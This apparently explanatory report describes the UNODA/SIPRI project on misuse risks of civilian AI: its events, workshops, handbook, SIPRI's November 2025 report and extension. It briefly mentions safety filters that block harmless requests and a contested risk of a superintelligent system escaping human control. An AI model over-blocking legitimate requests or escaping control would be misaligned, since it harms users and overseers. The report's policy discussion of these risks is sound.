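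### Dialogues, podcasts and blog posts

The first expert dialogue took place online on 13 and 14 September 2023, more than eight months into the project's probable term. Fifteen experts from industry, academia, civil society and government mapped ways people could misuse civilian AI and considered how aware its developers were of the risks. SIPRI announced the meeting as the first of two, but the series grew to seven dialogues and two public panels. At one of the panels, in May 2024, specialists discussed what AI developers could learn from the biotech industry, a question the Annex's drafters had raised.

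UNODA and SIPRI also held six closed roundtables with companies, ranging from leading AI developers to small firms. According to Boulanin and colleagues, representatives of the largest companies said in spring 2025 that they preferred light national regulation to rules from an international body such as the UN. They doubted that a UN-led process could adapt quickly enough. Company representatives were also wary of publishing details of their safety tests, which could help someone get around the safeguards. Small firms wanted practical help, such as checklists and basic ways to screen customers.

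The first podcast episode was out by 10 October 2023, when UNODA published *Want to learn more about AI and peace and security?* (2023). Ovink and Boulanin introduced the series, then mostly interviewed guests. UNODA's *Not so peaceful technology?* lists ten episodes, including one with Emily Bender, a linguist known for her work on the risks of large language models. In another, Brendan Schulman of the robot maker Boston Dynamics discussed how to keep its machines from becoming weapons. Several episodes match topics in the Annex, such as risk assessment and responsible publishing, but none of the descriptions mentions export controls, which the drafters had also wanted to cover.

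The last of the blog's ten posts, by Ovink, appeared in *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*. In an earlier post, Leonard Günzel, who works on underwater robots, recalled a colleague joking that once the project was over, their partner could paint the yellow research robot grey and sell it to the military. The joke made Günzel wonder whether the work had been helping the military all along.

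The ninth post, by Ludovic Righetti and Boulanin, gives more practical advice. They argued that open research in robotics is probably more likely to lead to harm than open research in nuclear science or biology, because making a robotic weapon from commercial parts takes far fewer resources. A pathogen could still do much more damage than a home-made drone. They noted that bioRxiv and medRxiv, which host biology and health papers before peer review, screen submissions for dangerous material, while roboticists have little guidance. They suggested similar screening for high-risk robotics work, limits on who can download some code, and licences that forbid certain uses. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum* also ran the article in June 2025, so it reached engineers through the professional body that the drafters had in mind.

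### The student workshops

UNODA and SIPRI planned four two-day workshops for master's and doctoral students, all in EU cities. UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) has these details:

| City | Dates | University partners | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö | 16–17 November 2023 | Malmö University, Umeå University | 24 from 17 countries |
| Tallinn | 14–15 February 2024 | Tallinn University of Technology | 18 from 13 countries |
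| Lisbon | 6–7 June 2024 | Instituto Superior Técnico, University of Lisbon | 18 from 11 countries |
| Brussels | 20–21 November 2024 (announced) | VUB AI Experience Centre | not known |

The Tallinn programme included seminars, live polls and scenario-based exercises. Students looked for ways to misuse a technology in red-teaming exercises and for ways to prevent that misuse in blue-teaming exercises. They also drew up their own risk assessments and learned which international bodies deal with AI.

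The Brussels workshop very probably took place, although the only direct evidence is the call for applicants. Ovink counts five in-person workshops for graduate students, as do Boulanin and colleagues. Malmö, Tallinn, Lisbon and a later workshop in New York make four, so Brussels would be the fifth.

Ovink also wrote that work with doctoral students in 2024 alone brought together participants from 54 states. That is hard to reconcile with the attendance figures. The Tallinn and Lisbon groups came from 21 different countries in total, so Brussels would have had to add 33 more. The figure may come from adding up the country totals for all four workshops without removing repeats. Counted that way, Malmö, Tallinn and Lisbon total 41, and 13 countries at Brussels would make 54. This is only a guess, and it would mean that the 2024 figure included Malmö, which was held in 2023.

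The Annex required pairing an EU university with one from another region, but no university outside the EU appears among the partners for these four workshops. UNODA and SIPRI seem to have relied on open recruitment instead. For the Brussels workshop, students in most of the world could apply online, and the project paid for travel and accommodation. The organisers selected applicants for motivation and diversity and did not require knowledge of AI ethics or security.

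Open recruitment gave students at less prominent universities a chance that the Annex's preference for "high-profile" partners might have denied them. But it left no partner university in Africa or Asia with a stake in teaching the material again. It also did little for African participation in the first three workshops. UNODA names 29 countries that those students came from, and only Egypt is in Africa. Two of the countries represented at Malmö are not on the list, so the true number could be slightly higher.

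### New York and other outreach

The planned international workshop took place in New York on 8 and 9 May 2025, with New York University (NYU) as a partner. Researchers, teachers and students spent the first day at NYU discussing how to teach the risks of misuse in technical courses. On the second day, at UN headquarters, they met policymakers including Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies. The workshop was close to what the drafters had wanted, and it gave the project a university partner outside the EU.

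The team also held four roundtables with professors. One took place in Lisbon the day before the student workshop, with AI experts, curriculum developers and people who work on governance.

In October 2024, UNODA, SIPRI and the EU held a side event for diplomats at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. More than 60 people came. Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory told the audience that many researchers did not know policymakers wanted to work with them. In July 2025, UNODA and SIPRI spoke to over 200 people at the AI for Good summit in Geneva.

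Ovink continued this outreach in the autumn. According to UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025), he joined a panel at a robotics conference in Seoul on 27 September, in a session hosted by Google DeepMind and Seoul National University. On 13 October he met researchers at Princeton University's programme on science and global security, which has worked on arms control for decades.

### The handbook of July 2025

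Ovink, Boulanin and Palayer wrote the handbook, which UNODA published on 31 July 2025. They advise AI practitioners to assess the risk of misuse during their research and to consider how their choices about development and release affect it. Academics and doctoral students reviewed the text, so the project followed the Annex in using feedback to improve its teaching material. The practical chapter, UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), is a 21-page how-to guide. The handbook also has a risk management tool and classroom activities for professors. Its stated aim covers only diversion and misuse by "irresponsible actors", but its account of responsible AI also includes reliability, legal compliance, ethics and sustainability. A system could fall short on any of these without anyone misusing it.

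### SIPRI's report of November 2025

Boulanin and colleagues wrote the November 2025 report mainly for people who shape international AI policy, with AI practitioners as a second audience. They drew on published research, the project's events and the views of more than 200 experts. The report probably served as the final report the Annex required, since Ovink says it captures the main lessons from the activities.

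Besides misuse, the paper covered accidental risks, in which an AI system does harm that nobody intended, and structural risks, in which the progress of AI disrupts societies or the balance of power between states. A chatbot's errors can cause accidental harm, and many such errors can make it harder for citizens to know what to believe in a crisis. The structural risks include mass unemployment, overdependence on AI for thinking and judgement, and conflict over the minerals, water and land that the industry needs. The paper also discussed the possibility that a superintelligent system could escape human control, which it described as highly contested.

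Experts at the project's dialogues disagreed about how much generative AI had changed the risk of misuse. Nine of 14 thought it introduced new digital threats, such as new kinds of cyberattack, and eight of 15 thought it introduced new political threats. Only three of 11 thought it introduced new threats of physical attack. AI specialists tended to stress what was new, while specialists in a particular threat compared AI with earlier technologies and saw less change.

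Boulanin and colleagues argued that such disagreements need not delay action, because responsible innovation can prevent or reduce "most, if not all" of the risks. This is convincing for misuse and for many accidents, where a developer can test a system and change it before release, but much less so for structural risks. A careful laboratory can make its own model safer, but it can't stop other companies from replacing workers or two governments from competing for military advantage. They conceded that responsible innovation is no "cure-all", and their call for government action addresses these structural risks better.

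They also examined how companies test for misuse. In benchmarking, a company asks a model a fixed set of questions, for example about biological weapons, and scores the answers. This makes it easy to compare models, but a model can score misleadingly well if the questions were in its training data. In red-teaming, experts or another AI system try to get the model to behave harmfully. They can adapt as they go, but the work is slow, the results depend on the testers' skill, and there are few shared standards. Safeguards such as filters on a chatbot's answers can also slow the chatbot down or block harmless requests.

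Universities have different problems. Doctoral students at the workshops said it took a good deal of imagination to see how someone might misuse theoretical work. Professors said that junior researchers often publish without consulting their university's review board, even when required to. Researchers also get little credit for caution, because universities promote people for publishing. The authors therefore proposed that universities count responsible innovation towards promotion and teach it in technical classes.

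They advised AI companies to disclose more about their risk assessments, and to let vetted outsiders test models with the safety restrictions removed. They wanted governments to support education and independent testing, and to help small firms that can't afford specialists. Their main advice to international organisations was to coordinate better, because no UN body deals with the whole subject. They also suggested that the UN's new scientific panel on AI keep peace and security on its agenda permanently.

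### Planned and delivered outputs

The figures for delivered outputs come mainly from Ovink's tally at the end of the blog series:

| Output | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook | 1 | 1 |
| Podcast episodes | about 10 | 10 |
| Blog posts | 9–10 | 10 |
| Regional student workshops | 4 | 4, counting Brussels |
| International workshop | 1 | 1 |
| Expert dialogues | up to 9, including 2 public | 7, plus 2 public panels |
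| Private-sector roundtables | up to 6 | 6 |
| Final report | 1 | 1 |
| Roundtables with professors | no number set | 4 |
| Briefings to spread the results | as opportunities arose | 3 |

UNODA and SIPRI held as many dialogues and company roundtables as the plan allowed. This is a strong record of delivery, but it is little evidence of whether participants went on to work differently. The Annex called for surveys before and after the workshops, but UNODA's accounts of the workshops include no survey results. Such results could have given Boulanin and colleagues firmer evidence for their judgement that students' understanding of the risks remained superficial and uneven.

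### The extension to March 2026

UNODA asked for the no-cost extension on 17 October 2025. The Council of the European Union attributed the request to "substantial challenges in ensuring appropriate diversity", caused partly by growing difficulty in getting visas for participants from the Global South. It did not say which countries had refused or delayed visas, or how many people had missed events as a result.

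Holding all five in-person workshops in the EU or the United States probably made the problem worse, because most students from Africa, Asia and Latin America would have needed a visa even when the project paid their fare. The Council's solution was for UNODA to use the extra time for an activity in a "relevant region" of the Global South, to share the project's results and train people in civilian AI and policy.

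The Council dealt with the documents quickly. Its secretariat registered the Council of the European Union's *Proposal from the High Representative of the Union for Foreign Affairs* (2025) on 1 December, and an explanatory note from UNODA (2025) has the same date. Both were for the foreign relations counsellors' meeting on 4 December. The final text went to the agriculture and fisheries ministers' meeting of 11 December, according to the Austrian parliament's entry for the Council of the European Union's *Beschluss des Rates zur Änderung des Beschlusses (GASP) 2022/2269* (2025). The Council can adopt settled texts at any of its meetings, whatever the subject.

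The ministers adopted Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539 that day, and it took effect immediately. If the contribution agreement dates from the end of December 2022, the original term had less than three weeks left. The Council changed only the length of the term and added no money, so UNODA had to pay for the new activity from what remained of the original funding or from other sources.

### After the extension

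It is uncertain whether the activity in the Global South took place. Neither UNODA nor SIPRI appears to have published an account of it. Ovink's post, which is undated but cites the November 2025 report, does not include such an event in its tally. In February 2026, with about a month of the project left, SIPRI's *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security* described the project in the present tense and did not mention the activity. If UNODA did hold it, any lessons came too late to inform the handbook and the report.

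Ovink's post is the nearest thing to a public closing statement. It is unclear whether UNODA also held a closing event or whether the Council completed the evaluation that the 2022 Decision called for.

A second phase is also unconfirmed. In the amending Decision, the Council provided only for finishing the existing project. Ovink wrote that the need to engage the civilian AI community was "more urgent than ever", but did not announce a successor or a new funder. Continuing the project with new EU money under the same policy would require another Council decision.
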